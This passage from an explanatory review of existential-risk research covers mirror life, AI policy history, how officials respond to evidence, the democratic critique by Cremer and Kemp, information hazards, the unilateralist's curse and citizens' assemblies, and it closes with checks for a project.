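The case against building a mirror cell is strong even if Perrin is probably right. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one, so the benefit is small, and nobody could reverse a release. The harder question is whether to allow a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks it could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does. Adamala would not build one, because the remaining steps to a mirror cell would then be fairly straightforward.

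### Artificial intelligence

Academics warned about advanced AI for years before governments did much about it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and in 2018 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere published a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI. Ministers started to act only in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release showed the public what AI could do.

That May, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific policy proposals, which helps explain how so many people could sign it despite disagreeing about whether to pause development, license developers or test their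 models.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

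Another product changed attitudes in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, reported that the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve then called bank executives to a private briefing. Trump later signed an executive order on AI. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim expected Congress to reject a more ambitious bill, partly because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections. In December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

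The academic work still mattered, because it had trained people whom governments could hire. Jade Leung, for example, helped found FHI's AI governance team and later became chief technology officer of Britain's institute. But the timing suggests new AI systems did more than academic papers to get ministers' attention. It is too early to say whether their decisions have made a catastrophe less likely.

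### What the successes have in common

| | Asteroids | Nuclear winter | Mirror life | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request | Find 90% of the large ones | Make very deep cuts in arsenals | Do not create mirror organisms | Several, which conflict |
| Cheap first step | Use existing telescopes | None | Refuse grants | Test models |
| Existing body that could act | NASA | Defence ministries, which had reasons not to | Research funders | None at first |
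| Messengers | Astronomers, many close to NASA | Famous scientists, soon divided | Scientists who had once supported the research | Leading scientists, and companies with a financial interest |

The search for large asteroids and the request to funders about mirror life both had all four advantages. Warnings about nuclear winter had little in their favour except famous messengers. This pattern suggests that researchers are more likely to change policy when they ask a particular organisation to do one affordable thing that is already part of its job.

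The table doesn't show who would lose from action on each risk. No industry makes money from asteroid impacts, and few people had invested much in mirror bacteria, but nuclear weapons and AI matter a great deal to powerful governments and companies. The asteroid researchers may have succeeded mainly because nobody had a strong reason to oppose them, in which case their methods would not work as well on AI.

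Four well-known cases can't show why some warnings change policy, because they leave out the warnings that have been forgotten. Suppose respected scientists delivered 80 of 100 warnings and 16 of those changed policy, while 4 of the other 20 did. The success rate was 20 per cent for both groups. But someone who looked only at the 20 successes would see that respected scientists delivered 16 of them, and could wrongly conclude that their reputation made the difference.

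Chemists published a brief warning about mirror life in 1992, but public funders were still paying for work towards mirror cells 27 years later. The warning probably had little effect because the technology seemed too far away at the time. This is discouraging for researchers, because the best time to prevent a technology may be before people think it is feasible.

Influencing policy can also do harm, so counting policy changes alone can make a harmful outcome look like a success. In 1976, after an influenza outbreak at an army base, American scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. They had a clear request, respected people to deliver it and an existing agency to act on it, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but several hundred people developed a rare paralysing illness linked to the vaccine.

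A fairer test would use warnings chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could take the 15 issues from the *One Earth* horizon scan, record now which have a clear request and an affordable first step, and check in five years which ones governments have acted on.

### How officials respond to evidence

Economists have run better tests of whether research changes ordinary policies. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the team told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

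Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos reported a less hopeful result in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*. They followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their letters and other messages, for example to get people to pay a bill on time. The cities later used the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones. The strongest predictor was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities kept the new version about two-thirds of the time if they had, but only about one time in eight if the trial had required a new message.

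These results are compatible. The Brazilian mayors learned about a cheap measure they could start at once, while many of the American cities would have had to keep a new task going after the researchers left. Officials who are persuaded by the evidence still have to do that extra work.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to extreme risks. A mayor can copy a letter that has worked elsewhere and see within a year whether more people pay. Nobody can run a trial of preventing human extinction, so an official has to trust a model or an expert's judgement. A measure to reduce such a risk may also cost billions, need several ministries and show no benefit during the official's career. This suggests that information alone would have a smaller effect than it did in Brazil.

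The finding about existing messages probably carries over, because a new task is even harder to maintain when no disaster reminds people why they are doing it. It also fits the history of the asteroid search, which went well while astronomers could use existing telescopes. This is another reason to add an extreme scenario to a plan that a ministry already updates instead of writing a separate one.

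### Routes into government

In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes describe how they and their colleagues at CSER in Cambridge try to influence officials. The guide draws mostly on interviews and surveys of these colleagues, so it shows what they believe works.

Giving written evidence to a parliamentary committee is the easiest route, because the committee has asked for it. For a House of Lords inquiry into AI, the Cambridge team drafted a short paper, agreed on who would answer follow-up questions and later held workshops with other institutions. A researcher can submit evidence without any contacts, but may be one of hundreds who do.

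Briefings reach fewer people but allow them to ask questions. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers who speak to the Cabinet Office to follow a script. Researchers should also make clear which numbers are estimates, so that officials do not mistake a judgement for a measurement. Afterwards they can ask for the "action notes", which list what the officials agreed to do. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention usually meet in December, so an expert who wants to influence them should offer advice by about July.

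In a secondment, a researcher works inside a government body for a few months or years. Physics Today reports that CSER researchers have done this in agencies that deal with subjects such as arms control and online regulation. The AAAS fellowships, a long-running American scheme, place scientists in Congress and federal agencies for a year. A researcher inside government can find out which documents are due for revision and add a finding to one of them. This is probably the best way to apply the lesson from the American cities. The drawback is that researchers publish little during the placement, and Rios Rojas and colleagues note that applications for academic jobs usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work.

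Role-playing exercises let officials experience a decision instead of reading about it, but the officials may learn the wrong lesson. CSER has taken part in exercises meant to show military leaders how easily their decisions can raise the risk of conflict. The centre's director, S. M. Amadae, was struck by how little it took to persuade participants to add new kinds of weapons to their arsenals. Organisers could check whether an exercise changed anything by asking participants before it, after it and six months later to write down what they would do.

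According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, work by the university's own research centre, CSER, has led governments and AI companies around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it. The university also credits CSER with creating a parliamentary group on future generations, inspiring a campaign for a UK Future Generations Bill and changing international norms on publishing AI research.

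This is a self-assessment, and British universities have a financial reason to write generously about themselves, because the government uses such accounts to help decide how much research money each university gets. In 2021, these accounts counted for a quarter of the score. The parliamentary group is easy to verify, but the bill never became law. The claim about governments around the world is nearly impossible to test, because many other people were giving similar warnings and AI was advancing quickly.

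Lord Rees, one of CSER's founders, sat on the House of Lords committee whose 2021 report helped to change the UK's risk assessment. This change can be traced through documents, but Rees was one of several members, and the committee heard from many witnesses.

A research centre could produce better evidence of whether its work changes policy at little cost. Before each briefing, it could write down what the government department already plans to do and what the centre hopes will change. A year later, someone from outside the centre could interview the officials and compare what happened with that record. The centre should publish every result, including those for briefings that changed nothing.

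## Who should decide, and can the work itself do harm?

A researcher who persuades a government to act on an existential risk helps to decide which dangers and restrictions other people will live with. The best-known criticism of this influence is *Democratising Risk* (2021), which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote while working in the field, at FHI and CSER respectively. They agree that studying human extinction is vital, but argue that the most influential approach depends on values few people share, uses weak methods and favours remedies that could themselves lead to catastrophe.

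### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism with utilitarianism and transhumanism, the two commitments of the field's first wave. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "technological maturity" as close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible, and counts a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

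Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity's "potential" but leaves open what that potential is. He suggests that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. The steps towards safety also favour some futures over others. For example, many people would welcome slower technological development, but a transhumanist would see it as a loss.

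They propose separating the science from the ethics. Scientists would study what could cause a global catastrophe or extinction, while philosophers and the public would discuss why extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are worth protecting. A volcanologist could then estimate the risk of famine without having an opinion on settling space. Clearer terms would also prevent mistakes. For example, the media often report Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, when it includes catastrophes that people would survive. *Existential Risk Assessment*, by researchers at Kemp's own centre, similarly warns that terms like "existential catastrophe" can mix facts with values.

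The main reply is that many of the field's conclusions don't depend on the disputed values. Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test that counts only the lives of people alive today, and Cremer and Kemp accept that many ethical theories give reasons to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp's criticism matters most for conclusions that depend on longtermism, such as the conclusion that a disaster that kills a billion people can be neglected because civilisation would recover.

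### Methods and people

Cremer and Kemp would ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes. They think it is naive to ask whether it "is" an existential risk. They also think that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers such as AI, because there is little evidence to rule out any particular scenario.

Later evidence supports much of this. The 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, did little to settle the disagreement about extinction. The complaint about AI has held up less well. AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected, and government researchers can now test real systems for dangerous abilities, though nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on this scale.

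Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a dangerous technology. They point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and that a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. In the more recent warning about mirror life, researchers did ask for a technology not to be built, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Cremer and Kemp had already noticed that the field was more willing to propose bans in biology than in AI.

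Their description of a narrow group of researchers still holds, since most authors are men and most work in the United States or Britain. These researchers' ethical views may also be unusual. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

The field has widened its subjects and methods more than its membership. UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office, has worked with CSER on a report whose contributors included a specialist from the UK Health Security Agency. An anthology of the field's research reprinted the critique as its second chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) and included other chapters on democracy. Publishing this work is a good sign, but it doesn't give anyone outside the field a say in its recommendations.

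### Fear and emergency powers

Bostrom warned in 2013 that concern about existential risk could be used to justify oppressive security bureaucracies. In 2019, he described a possible world in which some new technology lets almost anyone cause mass destruction, and humanity might need real-time worldwide surveillance to survive. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for suspicious behaviour and sent police or drones to stop it.

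Bostrom also discussed the dangers of such a system. In an exchange about *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which attacks the proposal, its author accepts that Bostrom gives a reason for surveillance but does not conclude that we should adopt it. Cremer and Kemp consider this defence too generous. Bostrom's article appeared in a policy journal with a "Policy Implications" box, and he presented the idea in a popular talk. A politician who wanted more surveillance could quote the box and leave out his reservations.

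Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of its best-known surveillance powers was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an existential threat. Because an attack might leave only minutes to respond, the United States gave the president sole authority to launch its missiles. It also greatly expanded military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp think this secrecy did little to stop other countries from getting the bomb but made it harder for citizens to control their own armed forces.

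Emergency powers may not even save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since a government may use more of them when its response is already going badly.

These examples show that the danger is real, but they come from terrorism, war and natural disasters. Cremer and Kemp don't identify a case in which research on existential risk led a government to seize new powers. Their argument is still a good reason to write limits into any plan. For example, a law that allows food rationing after a volcanic eruption could expire after 60 days unless parliament renews it, and could exclude any power to ban protests or delay elections. Such limits would also help build public trust. Kinninmont and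 colleagues observe that many people already suspect governments of inventing global threats to justify taking power.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics say warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, for example, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial but disputes the criticism.

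Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

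Reading about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely throughout. The least reassuring result came from the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no significant change.

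The experiments measured opinions straight after a few minutes' reading. Although people can worry about two dangers at once, a minister may have time for a bill on only one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Distraction at that level is also hard to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI and helped technology executives dominate policy. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made people more worried about extinction. A government can also act on both kinds of harm, as the European Union's AI Act does by restricting the use of AI in hiring and setting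 rules for the most capable models. A better test would be to track regulators' budgets and staff for several years, to see whether work on discrimination shrinks when work on catastrophic risk grows.

### When true information is dangerous

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Details such as instructions for making a weapon can be dangerous, but so can the mere knowledge that something is possible, because rivals then know it is worth trying. Even repeating public information can do harm by drawing attention to it. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote in a 1999 memo, which a journalist later recovered from a computer in Kabul, that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

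Most research on existential risk carries little danger of this kind. A study of grain reserves, for example, could not be used to do much harm. Research on weaknesses is a harder case, because a list of the few faults that could cut off a country's electricity would help saboteurs as well as the engineers trying to fix them.

Scientists may also have to decide quickly and with poor information. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were making the same discovery. At first he resolved to tell no one, but after war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

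### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five teams have each made the same dangerous discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All five want to do the right thing, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41

The risk is therefore 41 per cent, even though each team is right nine times out of ten. With ten teams it would be 65 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

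Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken team can then block a useful release. In the table, each team also has an assumed 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful release.

| Rule for five teams | A harmful release goes ahead | A useful release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any team may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

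The Biological Weapons Convention's members face the problem in the last row, since any of them can block an agreement.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If all five teams rely on the same faulty safety test, they will all be right or wrong together, and every figure in the table becomes 10 per cent. Suppose instead that a shared mistake misleads everyone 5 per cent of the time and the remaining errors are independent, with each team still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. The chance of a harmful release then falls to about 28 per cent if any team may publish, but rises from 0.9 per cent to about 5 per cent under a majority vote. Five reviewers who trust the same expert are not much better than one, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also makes about popular opinion.

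Teams can reduce the danger without talking to each other by requiring stronger evidence when many others could act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a team's estimate is typically off by one unit, and the true values of projects vary by about the same amount. Two teams get the best results if each acts only when it estimates a benefit above 0.54 units. With four teams, the threshold rises to 1 unit. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly uses game theory to argue that fully rational people would not act on their first impression alone.

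*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants usually acted alone too often, even when others might have known more. They held back more when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. This is somewhat reassuring, since a few laboratories with a dangerous discovery would be in that position.

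The strongest objection is that society sometimes needs people who refuse to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. They add that we may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A government can correct a false accusation, but nobody can withdraw a method for making a pathogen once others have copied it.

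### Review without too much secrecy

The simplest remedy is to consult the other people who could release the information and find out why they haven't. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines that let most of the work continue. About 30 years later, after the publication of two papers that some thought could help people develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for such results and seek outside advice before publishing them.

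Staged disclosure gives defenders a head start. Computer security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the company more reason to fix the flaw. Staged disclosure works less well when the fix takes ten years, as it might for a power grid.

Outside review helps if the reviewers know things the team doesn't and have nothing to gain from publication. But consulting them can spread sensitive information, so the team should first describe the problem in general terms and share details only with reviewers who need them.

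Secrecy has drawbacks too. Tegmark and Bostrom could find the flaw in the safety case for the American particle accelerator because physicists had published their argument. If the physicists had kept it secret to avoid alarming people, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Secrecy also prevents consent, since people can't object to a danger they have never heard of. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published their findings. They argued that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy, and that exposing this was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

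A government can usually announce that a risk exists, what it has decided and who made the decision, without publishing the technical details. An independent reviewer with full access should check that officials are withholding only what would help an attacker, and not hiding their own mistakes.

### What happens when someone asks the public

Cremer and Kemp want panels of ordinary citizens to approve major policies on existential risk. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions and that voters won't tolerate dangers that could kill them. For instance, they cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons.

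The evidence on public caution is mixed. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Schubert and colleagues found that people's views on extinction also change with the wording of the question. A quick survey is therefore a poor way to obtain consent, although it can show what people haven't thought about.

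Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery to reflect the population, give them time to learn and question experts, and then ask for their recommendations. France's convention on climate change brought together 150 people from October 2019 and produced 149 proposals, including a new crime of ecocide. The government weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10. Britain's climate assembly had 108 members, 80 per cent of whom supported taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. Ordinary people can handle a complicated risk and accept costs to reduce it, but an assembly has little effect if nobody has to act on its recommendations.

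Organisers can also steer the result. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a review of British experience, concludes that recommendations reflect the experts and organisers as well as the members. One remedy is to let members discuss their priorities before hearing from experts. A more expensive remedy is to run two assemblies with different experts. If both reach the same conclusion, it is more likely to be the members' own.

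There has been less deliberation on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP 2023) asked members of the public to help rank the risks. Participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific danger. They also worried about misuse and relying too heavily on technology that nobody understands. This fits the democratic critique fairly well, since participants seemed to care as much about who was in charge as about what could go wrong.

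*The Odyssean Process* proposes combining expert horizon scans with citizens' panels. A commenter on the proposal objects that Britain already gives the public a large say in planning decisions, and that residents often block building that would benefit everyone else. Choosing panel members by lottery from the whole country should reduce this problem, because few would live next to the site. But a lottery can't give a vote to people in other countries or future generations, who may have the most to lose.

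Specialists should estimate how likely a pathogen is to escape from a laboratory, but citizens in an assembly are at least as well placed to say how much freedom or money they would give up to reduce that risk. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, recommend a similar division for extreme climate change, in which scientific assessments feed into open public deliberation. Elected politicians should still make the final decision, because voters can remove them, but they should have to explain publicly why they reject an assembly's recommendation.

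### Checks for a project

Before the work starts:

1. Write down whose lives count and what would count as a catastrophe. Check whether the likely recommendation would change if the far future had no special weight.
2. List who would bear the costs of that recommendation, and ask some of them what they think.
3. Imagine the worst use that a government, company or criminal could make of a successful result. If it is serious, agree now who can stop the project, and choose someone whose career doesn't depend on it.

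Before publication:

1. Separate what readers need in order to check the argument from details that would mainly help an attacker.
2. Estimate how many other groups could publish the same thing. If some have chosen not to, find out why.
3. Ask for reviews from people who use different data and have different funders. If they disagree about a release that nobody could reverse, wait.
4. Tell whoever can fix the weakness first, and set a date for publishing the rest.
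5. Give any proposed emergency power a narrow purpose, an expiry date and a body that can end it early.
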